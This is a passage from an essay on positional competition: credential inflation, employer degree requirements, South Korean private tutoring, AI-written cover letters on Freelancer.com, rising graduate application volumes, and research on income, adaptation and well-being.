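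The Norwegian estimate implies a t, the measure of positionality used earlier, of about 0.3. An assistant that considered only its user's earnings would recommend the additional year of school unless she could get more than 7.9% from another investment. The population gains only if that alternative pays less than 5.4%. If it pays between 5.4% and 7.9%, the advice would start a wasteful race.

Using Norway's average real interest rate over the period, 2.3%, Aryal and colleagues estimate the lifetime benefit of an additional year of education at about 439,000 kroner (roughly $55,000) to the worker and 290,000 kroner ($36,000) in additional output. These sums account for the earnings lost during the year but not for tuition or the effort of studying.

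## Have rising credentials expanded people's opportunities?

The Norwegian and Colombian studies measured what schooling did for particular groups of students. Over a longer period, whole populations have stayed in education, as an assistant would probably advise. The share of young American adults with college degrees rose from about 6% in 1950 to about a third by 2018, according to the Carolina Population Center's *Study by CPC Postdoctoral Scholar Horowitz* (2018). In the countries where education has expanded most, half to two-thirds of young people or more now continue past secondary school, but in roughly half of all countries fewer than one in five do, according to *Just Another Level?*. Scholars disagree about whether education expands because jobs require it or because people have to keep up with one another.

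### How credentials inflate

Fred Hirsch compared the second possibility to a crowd watching a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees any better and everyone is less comfortable. *The Diploma Disease* (1976), by the sociologist Ronald Dore, describes how this happens in hiring. A bus company hires conductors with a junior school certificate and clerks with a senior one. Schools then produce more holders of the senior certificate than there are clerks' jobs, and some of them apply to be conductors. The company prefers them because they have more schooling. Before long, anyone who wants to be a conductor needs the senior certificate, although the work hasn't changed.

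The sociologist Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that credential requirements benefit people who already hold good jobs by keeping competitors out. He also argued that schooling had grown much faster than the skill that jobs demanded.

Pay statistics alone cannot show whether rising credentials have expanded people's opportunities, as a small example illustrates. Suppose 100 workers compete for 20 good jobs that pay 50, 40 middling jobs that pay 30 and 40 poor jobs that pay 20. Workers learn nothing from their degrees, but employers fill the best jobs with graduates first.

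| Graduates | Average graduate pay | Average non-graduate pay | Graduates' pay advantage | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100% | 3,000 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 71% | 3,000 |
| 60 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 83% | 3,000 |

When the number of graduates rises from 40 to 60, their pay advantage grows because people without degrees lose the last middling jobs. Each person still has a good reason to get a degree, and an assistant that compared average pay with and without one would recommend it. But there are no more good jobs than before, and total pay has not changed. A large college wage premium (the gap in pay between graduates and other workers) is therefore compatible with credential inflation as well as with a real need for skill.

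Other evidence can distinguish the two explanations. If a job has come to need more skill, its tasks have changed and people without the new qualification do it less well. If the credential has inflated, the tasks are the same, existing staff without the credential do them just as well, and employers relax the requirement when they can't find enough applicants.

### Employers who ask for more

Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman of Harvard Business School studied 26 million American job postings in 2017. They found that 67% of advertisements for production supervisors asked for a college degree, while only 16% of people doing that job had one (Fortune's *CEO Daily*, 2017). Fuller and Raman considered as many as 6 million jobs to be at risk of "degree inflation". Employers were using the degree as a stand-in for basic abilities such as working with spreadsheets.

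Employers may have had good reason to ask for a degree in 67% of supervisor postings when only 16% of working supervisors had one. Many of those supervisors started when degrees were rarer, and the job may have become more technical since. Fuller (2022) argues that from the early 2000s many employers added degree requirements to jobs that had not changed, but comparing postings with staff cannot establish that by itself.

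The recession that began in 2007 is a better test because it suddenly gave employers more applicants to choose from. In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance analysed 36.2 million online job postings from 2007, 2010 and 2012. To rule out a change in the mix of jobs on offer, they compared postings by the same employer for the same job title in the same state. The share of these postings that required at least a bachelor's degree rose from 21% in 2007 to 31% in 2010. Within an occupation, each additional percentage point of state unemployment was associated with a 0.6-point rise in the share of postings that required a degree.

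A weak economy might also change the work itself, for instance by leading firms to automate. Modestino and colleagues therefore studied soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, 200,000 to 300,000 of whom joined the American labour force each year for reasons unrelated to local business. Employers asked for more education and experience in the states and occupations that received more veterans. This is strong evidence that some requirements depend on which workers are available.

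Modestino and colleagues estimate that the greater supply of job seekers explains only 18% of the rise in education requirements between 2007 and 2010, or a little under two of roughly ten percentage points. They cite other research that links lasting increases to technology and investment. Hiring a better-educated supervisor is also not necessarily a waste, if she does the job better.

When the labour market recovered, employers lowered their requirements. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016), in *Downskilling*, found that between 2010 and 2014 each one-point fall in local unemployment went with a fall of about 0.27 points in the share of jobs requiring a degree. Areas where the fracking boom had drawn workers away showed the same pattern, even in industries with no connection to gas. Modestino and colleagues conclude that the fall in requirements reversed much of the cyclical increase.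 Employers adjust their requirements to the supply of available workers. This counts against the strict version of Dore's account, in which requirements only rise.

### What a degree buys when more people have one

If the number of good jobs grows more slowly than the number of graduates, some graduates must end up in jobs that used to go to people without degrees. Horowitz (2018), in *Relative Education and the Advantage of a College Degree*, looked for this effect in American survey data from 1971 to 2010, covering people born over a span of 70 years. He scored occupations by the verbal, quantitative and analytic skill they demand, and checked whether a degree led to less demanding work in generations where more people had one. He concluded that it did, and that the spread of college degrees erodes their value.

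That result has not held up well. Furey (2021), in *Relative to Whom?*, noted that the survey changed its education question in 1992, so the group without degrees wasn't the same before and after. That group also combined high school dropouts with people who had some college. When Furey compared college graduates with high school graduates, or with people who had some college, the college graduates' relative advantage in using skills persisted as education expanded. A team that tried to reproduce the original result without Horowitz's data got a key coefficient with the opposite sign, according to an entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Relative Education and the Advantage of a College Degree*. Horowitz (2021), in *Next Steps for the Relative Education Hypothesis*, accepted that the estimates were unstable and proposed treating his and Furey's as a range. He added that absolute and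 relative effects can move in different directions. In the last row of the table above, for example, graduates' relative advantage rises while their average pay falls.

Graduates' rank falls almost automatically as more people earn degrees. If graduates held all the best-paid positions, the median graduate would be at the 95th percentile when 10% of people had degrees and at the 80th when 40% did. *Has the Position of College Graduates Worsened* (2026), from the think tank People's Policy Project, argues that this explains much of the frustration of people who expected college to lead to the upper middle class. The argument is about rank, not income, since a graduate today may be richer than one who ranked higher decades ago.

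Research across countries mostly finds that as degrees become more common, they lead to lower-status jobs. *How did occupational returns to education change over time* (2024) finds that the gain in occupational status from education has fallen overall, which is consistent with schooling growing faster than the number of high-status jobs. In China, where universities expanded rapidly from 1999, *The dynamic impact of higher education on youth employment opportunities and quality* reports that graduates' employment advantage over others has declined steadily since 2011. Economic growth slowed in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the increase in graduates, who numbered 9.09 million a year by 2021.

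Skill might protect graduates from losing status as their degrees become common. Araki and Kariya (2022), in *Credential Inflation and Decredentialization*, compared 91,217 adults aged 25 to 54 in 26 countries, using an index of occupational status and tests of literacy and numeracy. Short degrees below bachelor's level brought less status in countries where they were common, even to people with high test scores. In countries where bachelor's and higher degrees were common, those degrees brought less status only to holders without high skills. Araki and Kariya infer that employers in those countries rely more on skill and less on the credential.

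The contrast between skilled and less skilled graduates is weaker than this conclusion suggests. For each additional percentage point of adults with at least a bachelor's degree, the status advantage of having one shrinks by 0.005 for holders without high skills and by 0.004 for those with them. Both figures have a standard error of 0.002, and only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The study also compares countries at a single point in time. Araki and Kariya found no link between the value of degrees and how much more educated a country's young people were than its old.

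Even so, the estimates give an idea of how much less a bachelor's degree is worth where more people have one. They imply that, for someone without high skills, its status advantage is about a quarter smaller in a country where 35% of adults have at least that much education than in one where 12% do.

### The case that jobs needed the skill

The main argument against credential inflation is that employers kept paying graduates more even as their numbers rose sharply. An older OECD brief, *What are the earnings advantages from education*, found that people with tertiary education earned about 1.6 times as much as those who stopped after secondary school, and that rising attainment did not seem to have reduced the value of qualifications. The advantage was largest in countries with few graduates, as both theories would predict.

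The economists David Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain the persistent premium as a race between education and technology. New technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools raise the supply, and the pay gap widens when demand grows faster than supply. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), wider pay gaps between education levels explain 75% of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38% from 2000 to 2017. Growth in the demand for college workers seems to have slowed recently.

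The premium can persist even when credential inflation is all that is happening, so data on the jobs themselves are better evidence. According to Pew Research Center figures reproduced by the University of Virginia's Cooper Center, American employment grew by 50% between 1980 and 2015. Employment in occupations that demand more analytical skill grew by 77%, and in those that demand more social skill by 83%. So the stock of good jobs grew, unlike in the example, but it didn't triple or quadruple, as the number of graduates did in some parts of the country.

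*Coping with Change* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2016) adds that measured skills, as opposed to certificates, pay more in countries that have recently grown faster. This fits the idea that skill helps people adapt to new kinds of work. Stricter sorting of workers alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

*Do the labour market returns to university degrees differ* finds that young people in Australia with weak school results benefited from a degree at least as much as others on six labour market outcomes. This is evidence against the concern that expansion admitted students who gain little from university. However, the comparison stops at age 25 or 26 and covers only completed degrees, and weaker students are more likely to drop out. It also measures private returns, which would be high in the bus company too.

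Benefits outside work are harder to dismiss as positional, since one person's good health doesn't make her neighbour ill. But they count as benefits of education only if schooling causes them. In China, graduates report fewer depressive symptoms than other people, yet *The Effects of College Education on Depressive Symptoms* used the 1999 university expansion to isolate the effect of college and found none, though this is only one outcome in one country. The economist Thomas Dee reported in 2004 that additional schooling made Americans more likely to vote and more supportive of free speech. A more tolerant population benefits everyone, but votes are partly positional because each one counts for less when more people vote.

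### Where the two sides can agree

People who believe in credential inflation and people who don't can both accept that a degree still pays off financially for most people who finish one, that the number of skilled jobs has grown but the number of graduates has grown faster, and that employers adjust some requirements to the applicants they can get. They disagree about how much of the additional schooling was necessary, and hiring data can't settle this because they rarely include job performance.

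Opportunities expanded for some groups. *Educational Attainment and the Evolution of Cumulative Earnings* follows 45 American birth cohorts and finds robust growth in women's long-run earnings at every level of education, especially for those with degrees. Among men with only a bachelor's degree, earnings were largely stagnant from one cohort to the next, except for those born between 1951 and 1965. Much of women's gains surely came from better access to careers as well as to schooling. The men's record is closer to what an arms race would produce, since more of them paid for degrees that led to about the same earnings as before. Still, a man who skipped college would usually have earned less.

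Family background also still matters. *Is College Really "the" Equalizer* (Zheng et al., 2026) finds that people from disadvantaged families gain substantially from a degree, but no more than their better-off peers. Sending everyone to college would therefore help disadvantaged people without narrowing the gap between the two groups.

### Private tutoring in South Korea

South Korea comes closer than most countries to measuring the effort that goes into educational competition, because its government surveys what families spend on private lessons. Families spent 29.2 trillion won (about $20 billion) in 2024, up 60.1% in ten years (IANS, *Spending on private education in S. Korea jumps 60 pc*). Spending per student, participation and hours of study all rose that year, even though there were fewer students (Choi, 2025, *Private education spending hits record high in South Korea*).

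Not all of the rise in spending reflects extra effort. Lessons have become more expensive, and IANS reports the ministry's view that families, more of which have two incomes, have more to spend. The rise in hours and participation is stronger evidence of extra effort, because higher prices should have reduced both.

A campaign group quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Citizen Group* attributes part of the 2024 increase to a sudden expansion of medical school admissions. The expansion could intensify competition even though it added places, because it brought a very attractive career within reach of students who had ruled it out, and in the contest model a larger total prize draws more effort. Uncertainty about admissions rules may have had the same effect.

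In 2025 the total fell by 5.7% to 27.5 trillion won, the first decline since 2020, according to The Financial News (2026). The Asia Business Daily reports that participation dropped from 80.0% to 75.7%. The education ministry attributes the decline to after-school programmes and public broadcast lectures. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations told The Financial News that stagnant real incomes had pushed families to breaking point.

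The figures suggest that some families stopped paying for lessons while the rest kept competing. The drop in participation alone is enough to explain nearly all of the fall in spending, and the number of students also fell, so families who still paid must have spent about as much per child as the year before, or more. The gap between households also remains wide. Those with a monthly income of at least 8 million won spent 662,000 won a month per student, while those with less than 3 million spent 192,000.

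The proportion of Koreans aged 25 to 34 with a tertiary qualification was already close to 70% in the mid-2010s and has hardly changed since, according to the OECD's yearly statistics. So a decade of growth in tutoring did not come with a matching growth in degrees. The extra tutoring may have changed who got into the most sought-after universities, but places at the top are limited by definition.

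Tutoring could still have taught students more. The available evidence is discouraging but, except for very young children, indirect. The OECD reports that 33% of Korean adults have low literacy and that literacy has been declining, but many of them are older people who left school long before the present tutoring boom. Higher numeracy is associated with only 5% higher wages in Korea, among the smallest gains in the OECD's survey. The Asia Business Daily's *Minimal Academic Achievement Effects of Private Education for Infants and Toddlers* reports that a Korean childcare research institute found minimal effects of private lessons on very young children's achievement, yet 81.2% of five-year-olds take them.

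In Korea, therefore, effort has kept growing with no visible growth in places. This doesn't show that tutoring is useless, or that families would stop if they knew it was. A parent who suspects that the lessons teach little may keep paying because everyone else does.

### Dropping the degree requirement

American employers have been moving away from degree requirements for several years. Fuller notes that many large corporations announced they would drop them in much of their hiring. The change began before the pandemic, reaching nearly half of middle-skill occupations between 2017 and 2019. Unemployment was low in those years, so part of the change fits the pattern Modestino and colleagues found, although many employers may have meant it to last.

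Hiring changed much less than the advertisements did. In 2024 Fuller, Matt Sigelman and Alex Martin compared the people large American firms hired before and after dropping a degree requirement. The share of recruits without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points in those roles, and the new policies affected fewer than one in 700 hires nationwide in a year. An employer who no longer asks for a degree can still prefer applicants who have one. *How returns to skills depend on formal qualifications* reports international findings consistent with this preference. Tested skills make less difference to the occupational status of less-educated adults than to that of people with intermediate qualifications, as if employers judged less-educated adults by their certificates.

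The wage gain from education has declined. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, in a 2026 chapter for the OECD, compare adults surveyed between 2011 and 2018 with those surveyed in 2022 and 2023. In the later survey, adults with an additional 3.1 years of education earned 15% more. In a narrower comparison that accounts for occupation, the wage gain from education fell by 2.2 percentage points between the surveys, while the gain from numeracy barely changed. The university wage premium has stagnated after decades of growth and has begun to fall in the United States and Britain.

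Lassébie and colleagues mention AI as one possible cause, because workers without degrees can now do some tasks that used to require a graduate. Generative AI is an unlikely explanation for the change they measured, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when interviews for the later survey were already under way, and wages adjust slowly. Labour markets were also unusually tight in 2022 and 2023, which helps less-educated workers, and there were more graduates than a decade earlier. The survey data cannot separate the effects of these possible causes.

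In a 2025 study that Lassébie and colleagues cite, Matthew Bone, Eugenia González Ehlinger and Fabian Stephany found that British employers had become less likely to mention degrees when advertising for people with AI skills. The employers may have relaxed the requirement because such people were scarce, just as other employers did when unemployment fell after 2010. This evidence is suggestive but narrow, and a reliable estimate of how AI affects the demand for credentials across the whole economy still seems to be missing.

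Applicants may also collect other credentials instead. Lassébie and colleagues recommend skills passports and micro-credentials, which certify a short course or a single ability. In their data, people who took short unaccredited training in the past year earn 6.2% more than similar people who did not. But courses that last a day are associated with about the same wage advantage as courses that last more than a week. A one-day course is unlikely to teach skills as valuable as those taught in a longer one, so much of the 6.2% probably reflects which workers take courses or are sent on them. If employers began to treat such certificates as a sign that someone is that kind of worker, everyone else would have a reason to get them too.

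## What happened when AI made job applications cheap to write?

When AI made cover letters easy to write, applicants and employers both reacted within months, because a letter takes only minutes. Competition over credentials takes longer to change, since credentials take years to earn and employers are slow to revise how they treat them. Job applications are the closest observed case of many people getting the same individually useful help in a contest with few winners. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs that records every application and launched its own AI writing tool in 2023.

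The tool helps its own user without regard for the other applicants, as an empowerment-maximizing assistant would. But it is not such an assistant, because it writes a letter for a job the worker has already chosen and gives no advice about which jobs to seek or which skills to learn.

### A button that writes the letter

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a task, such as building a website. Workers around the world bid on it with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks these bids mainly by each worker's past jobs and reviews. The employer can start a private chat, known as a callback, with some of the workers before hiring one of them or nobody.

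On 19 April 2023, the platform launched its AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, the tool drafts a letter from the job description and information about the worker. Only workers who paid for a "Plus" plan or better could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. The average job drew about 51 bids. Almost two thirds of the workers with access to an AI cover-letter tool tried it, and it wrote about 17% of all cover letters sent after its launch. Workers sent more than three quarters of those AI-written letters within a minute of clicking on the tool.

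Cui and colleagues measured how well a letter fitted its job by comparing its words with those in the posting, giving more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It rises when a letter repeats the employer's keywords, so it measures tailoring rather than overall quality. Even so, before the launch, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

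### A small gain for the user

Cui and colleagues compared 3,853 workers who had access to the tool with 14,395 who did not, before and after its launch. Access raised the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool for a particular letter raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most.

Access also raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, a relative gain of 5.2%. Cui and colleagues say this estimate is not robust. It assumes that callbacks would have followed the same trend in both groups without the tool, and plausible departures from that assumption could erase the gain. The groups differed from the start, with workers who had access sending about 19 bids in an active week and the others about two. The estimate also assumes that the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI released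 five weeks before the tool launched, had settled by the launch.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much access helped an individual worker in a market where others also had it, not how much workers gained as a group. If the total number of callbacks stayed the same, most of the 0.38-point gap would be a loss to workers without the tool. Workers with access sent about 85% of all bids, so they would gain 0.06 points while everyone else would lose 0.32.

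### Employers discount the letters

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change began in the first month. The link with callbacks weakened by about half among employers who had already hired on the platform and by 29% among other employers.

The link also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters the tool wrote. Workers who still wrote their own careful letters apparently benefited less from them because others had the tool, which would be a positional externality. However, some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, so the 36% may overstate the loss to people who used no AI.

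Employers relied more on reputation instead, and the link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or completed work, or in the prices workers asked for and received. They judged this from charts over time, which could hide a change of a few percent.

### Why the letters had mattered

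In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a longer period on the same platform, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18. They used click records to measure how long each worker took to apply after opening a job posting.

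Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of winning a job as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. The same worker wrote higher-scoring proposals when she spent longer on them. Workers who won a job were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating if they had spent longer on the proposal. A tailored proposal therefore revealed effort that employers could not observe, which made it a signal in Spence's sense.

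That connection no longer held once AI could write the proposals. By 2024, among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took more time scored lower on average. High scores no longer predicted good work, and a standard deviation in score was worth only $15. Scores were more spread out than before, but employers could learn less from the differences between proposals. The value of a standard deviation of reputation rose from $28 to $46, which supports Cui and colleagues' finding about reputation.

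These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the market may have contributed, but the timing suggests that AI played a large part. The advantage of a high-scoring proposal started to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and shrank further after the platform launched its own tool.

### A simulated market without signals

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information and took no effort to write. Employers in the simulation can judge workers only by their prices and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

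| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Workers' surplus is their pay minus the cost of doing the work and applying for it, and employers' surplus is the value of the work minus what they pay for it. Able workers lose partly because their costs tend to be higher, so they struggle to compete on price. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, so employers' surplus stays about the same.

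In the earlier example of Spence's model, with equal numbers of able and less able workers, even the able workers were better off without the signal because they saved more on schooling than they lost in pay. Workers in the simulation save very little without the signal, since a proposal took about a minute and a half, and they lose more than that in pay.

The real market changed less than the simulated one because employers still gave some weight to tailored proposals. The average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop in pay, but competition from many new workers could also explain the decline.

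The simulation also suggests that reputation is a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, employers who turned to reputation gave up a fairly good guide for a much weaker one. But the model infers ability from the effort workers put into proposals, and may miss qualities that show up in reviews.

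### Did workers put in more effort?

On Freelancer.com, the gain to users was small and uncertain. Total hiring and pay showed no visible gain, as the arms-race hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts more effort, but workers spent less time on each application. The table compares Galdin and Silbert's data from before and after ChatGPT's release.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
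| Minutes per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Applicants' total minutes per job | 43 | 68 |
| Applications per worker | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Total minutes per worker | 15 | 14 |

The total-minute rows are rough calculations from the averages. Galdin and Silbert had valid times for only about 70% of applications, and the later times come from the last few months of their data. The later period is also about three months shorter than the earlier one.

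The total time applicants spent on each job rose by more than half, mainly because more people applied. Each worker spent about as long on applications as before. The number of different workers who applied rose by 46%, while applications per worker rose by 23%. AI may have drawn in some of the new applicants by making it easier to apply, but others may have applied because they had lost work elsewhere.

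Workers sent more applications and tailored them better, while the total time per worker stayed about the same. This fits the contest model described earlier, in which people produce more when each unit takes less work, so their total work doesn't change. The match could also be a coincidence, since most people in the data applied only a few times and the mix of workers changed.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job instead of 12, while the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 3%. Some of the burden of easier letter writing therefore fell on employers, who were not competing for work.

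Workers could still start competing on effort by editing what the AI writes. Cui and colleagues found that when a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual between generating a letter and sending it, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44% for letters the tool wrote. This may be because workers spent longer on applications for jobs that suited them. But if editing does help that much, assistants that each considered only their own user's chances would all recommend more of it.

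### Experiments with applicants and recruiters

Freelancers usually have past reviews to show, but someone applying for a first full-time job does not. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested cover letters for such jobs in spring 2024. They recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, and randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies then graded the letters without knowing which students had used ChatGPT.

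The letters written with ChatGPT were better by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants improved most. But recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the people who had used it. ChatGPT improved the standard parts of a letter, such as the introduction, but not the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, which mattered more to recruiters. It reduced grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. With only 137 student applicants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now.

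In a second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the same letters. Those who knew which letters involved AI gave higher marks to strong letters written without it, and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Recruiters who had to guess whether a letter involved AI did no better than chance. A strong writer could therefore gain by proving that she wrote her letter herself, but she would need evidence beyond the letter.

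Writing help can also have benefits beyond moving one applicant ahead of another. In an experiment discussed by both Cui and colleagues and Abbas Nejad and colleagues, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave randomly chosen job seekers on an online platform a tool that corrected their writing. The tool made them more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. Clearer writing may have helped employers see what applicants could do. But the experiment compared people with and without the tool, so the extra hires may have come partly at the expense of applicants who lacked it.

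### More applications for each job

If letters no longer set applicants apart, people can try to improve their odds by applying for more jobs. Suppose 100 people compete for ten similar jobs. If each applies for all ten instead of two, employers have 1,000 applications to read instead of 200, and still fill only ten jobs. As long as applying takes almost no effort, each applicant has a reason to apply more widely whatever the others do. Wider applying has some value if it matches people and jobs that suit each other, but that has to be weighed against the time employers spend reading so many applications.

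Cui and colleagues found no large increase in applications after the writing tool's launch, and suggest that the platform's monthly limits on bids may explain this. Most employers elsewhere have no such limits. In Britain, large employers received 140 applications per graduate vacancy in 2025, the most since records began in 1991, according to Claire Tyler's *The application explosion* (2026), an analysis for the Institute of Student Employers.

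Much of that rise came before generative AI. The institute, known as ISE, counted 38 applications per vacancy in 2002/3 and more than twice as many by 2022/3. The next survey found a 59% increase to 140, according to HRreview's *Graduate job applications hit record high*. That implies about 88 the year before, so the number rose by about 50 in the first full recruiting year after ChatGPT's release.

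The exact number of applications per post is uncertain. The 2025 survey reported an average of 140, the same as the year before, but also a 14% increase, perhaps because different employers took part. In the earlier survey, employers received 1.2 million applications for about 17,000 posts, or 71 per post. The published average of 140 is probably higher because it gives a small, popular employer as much weight as a large one.

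Fewer vacancies explain some of the increase. Graduate recruitment fell by 8% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025). Applicants also carry over from one year to the next. According to the research firm High Fliers, cited in HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years*, applications had doubled since 2023 and three years' worth of graduates were now looking for jobs. But 38% of the employers in Tyler's survey received more applications even though their hiring had not grown. She lists four causes: AI, a tighter job market, less selective applicants and employers' efforts to attract a wider range of people.

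American figures are less reliable. Axios (2026) reports a recruiting firm's claim that recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Slower hiring would raise that ratio even if people sent no more applications, and *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) notes that American hiring has slowed since late 2022.

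Nobody seems to have published a good measure of how many applications software now sends without a person's involvement. Freelancer.com's data provide indirect evidence, because some applications lack a normal record of the worker opening the job posting. Galdin and Silbert think most of these come from people who use software to collect postings. These applications made up about 40% of the total before ChatGPT and 24% afterwards, so the data show no sign that automation grew.

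AI has also made job postings easier to write. In another experiment by Wiles and Horton, employers who had AI help were 19% more likely to post a job, according to an opinion article in City Journal. Cui and colleagues report that the extra postings did not increase matches between workers and employers.

*Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) argues that easier applications have been changing the American labour market since job advertisements moved online. In its model, employers who receive more applications screen more strictly and wait longer for a better candidate, so some people find work as quickly as before while employers keep rejecting others. Job seekers had been out of work for an average of 3.2 months in the 1990s and 5.3 months by the late 2010s, and the increase was larger in sectors where online job search was more common. That pattern fits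 the model, but other differences between sectors could also explain it.

Bagga and Mann then add AI to the model. AI makes applying even easier, but it also makes applications less informative, which offsets roughly half of the effect of that added ease. On balance, AI speeds up the changes that online search began. Some people might therefore end up with fewer realized options, even though each of them can reach more employers than before.

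### Tests, interviews and reputations

Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a loop in which applicants used AI to get past filters, the number of applications grew, and recruiters added AI filters. They also relied on "gut checks" and became suspicious of résumés that matched the job description too closely. The Dutch experiment suggests that such checks are unreliable, so recruiters may be rejecting people who wrote their résumés without AI.

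Other employers are changing what they ask applicants to do. Tyler reports that some now give online tests before video interviews and use an automated score to decide who goes further. Some have dropped recorded video interviews because applicants read out AI-written answers, and others hold live interviews earlier. A live interview is harder to fake, but it takes the applicant's time as well as the employer's. If employers interviewed many more people, each applicant could spend more time on applications even though letters take almost no time to write. The changes could also save time if an early test spares people a long application for a job they had no chance of getting. Tyler does not measure how common these changes are.

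Referrals and past work are also harder to imitate than a letter. According to the City Journal article, students and recent graduates will suffer most from a shift toward referrals and past work because they have few contacts and little work to show. That is plausible, but there seem to be no good figures on whether employers rely more on referrals than they did before generative AI.

On Freelancer.com, 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the platform, compared with 71% before. At the same time, employers were giving more weight to reviews, which workers can earn only by winning jobs. An assistant might well advise a newcomer to bid very low to get her first reviews. If many newcomers did this, most would still lose, and those who won would have accepted lower pay.

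## Do income and wealth gains for everyone raise well-being?

A whole population can become richer, even though freelancers who bid for the same job can't all win it. If assistants made their users more productive, everyone could have better housing, food and medical care. Yet people in many countries that have grown much richer report about the same satisfaction with life as a generation ago. Researchers have two main explanations, and only one implies that income is a positional good.

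### Adaptation and comparison

Hedonic adaptation is the return of reported well-being toward its earlier level after circumstances change. A woman whose salary doubles may be delighted at first, then get used to her larger flat and start wanting a house. This could happen even if nobody else's salary changed. The other explanation is social comparison, in which she judges her salary against other people's. Her satisfaction stays higher as long as she is ahead of them, and falls back when their salaries double too.

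The table shows what would happen to her satisfaction if either explanation were the whole story.

| | Soon after the gain | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Only she gains | Adaptation: higher. Comparison: higher. | Adaptation: back to its earlier level. Comparison: still higher. |
| Everyone gains | Adaptation: higher. Comparison: unchanged. | Adaptation: back to its earlier level. Comparison: unchanged. |

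If a raise stops satisfying a worker because she gets used to it, her raise takes nothing from anyone else. She may still regret the effort she put into getting it, but an assistant could prevent that by forecasting her satisfaction better. If her satisfaction depends instead on how her income compares with other people's, a correct forecast isn't enough. The raise does benefit her while others' incomes stay the same, but each person's raise makes the others less satisfied, which is a positional externality that adaptation doesn't produce.

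Long-run national statistics belong in the bottom right cell, where adaptation and comparison both predict no lasting gain, so these statistics cannot show which explanation is right. Lottery winners are more informative about adaptation because they get richer while others don't. Salary disclosures are more useful for studying comparison because people learn what others earn without anyone's pay changing.

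### Lottery winners

The best-known study of adaptation, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), compared only 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00 on average and the non-winners at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events than the non-winners.

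The paralysed group averaged 2.96, significantly below the controls, so the study doesn't show that we adapt to almost anything, though people often cite it as proof of that. It also included only 22 winners, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

In 2006, the psychologists Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon proposed several revisions to the theory that everyone returns to a neutral level of happiness. They argued that most people's usual level is above neutral and differs from person to person, and that moods and life satisfaction can move in different directions. Their most important revision was that a person's usual level can change. In a German study that followed people for 17 years, about a quarter were significantly more or less satisfied with their lives in the last five years than in the first five.

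A much larger lottery study supports the view that gains can last. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, who had won $277 million between them, 5 to 22 years after a draw. It compared people who had the same chance of each prize but won different amounts, so luck alone decided who became richer. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing the survey data, so they could not choose a method because it gave a striking result.

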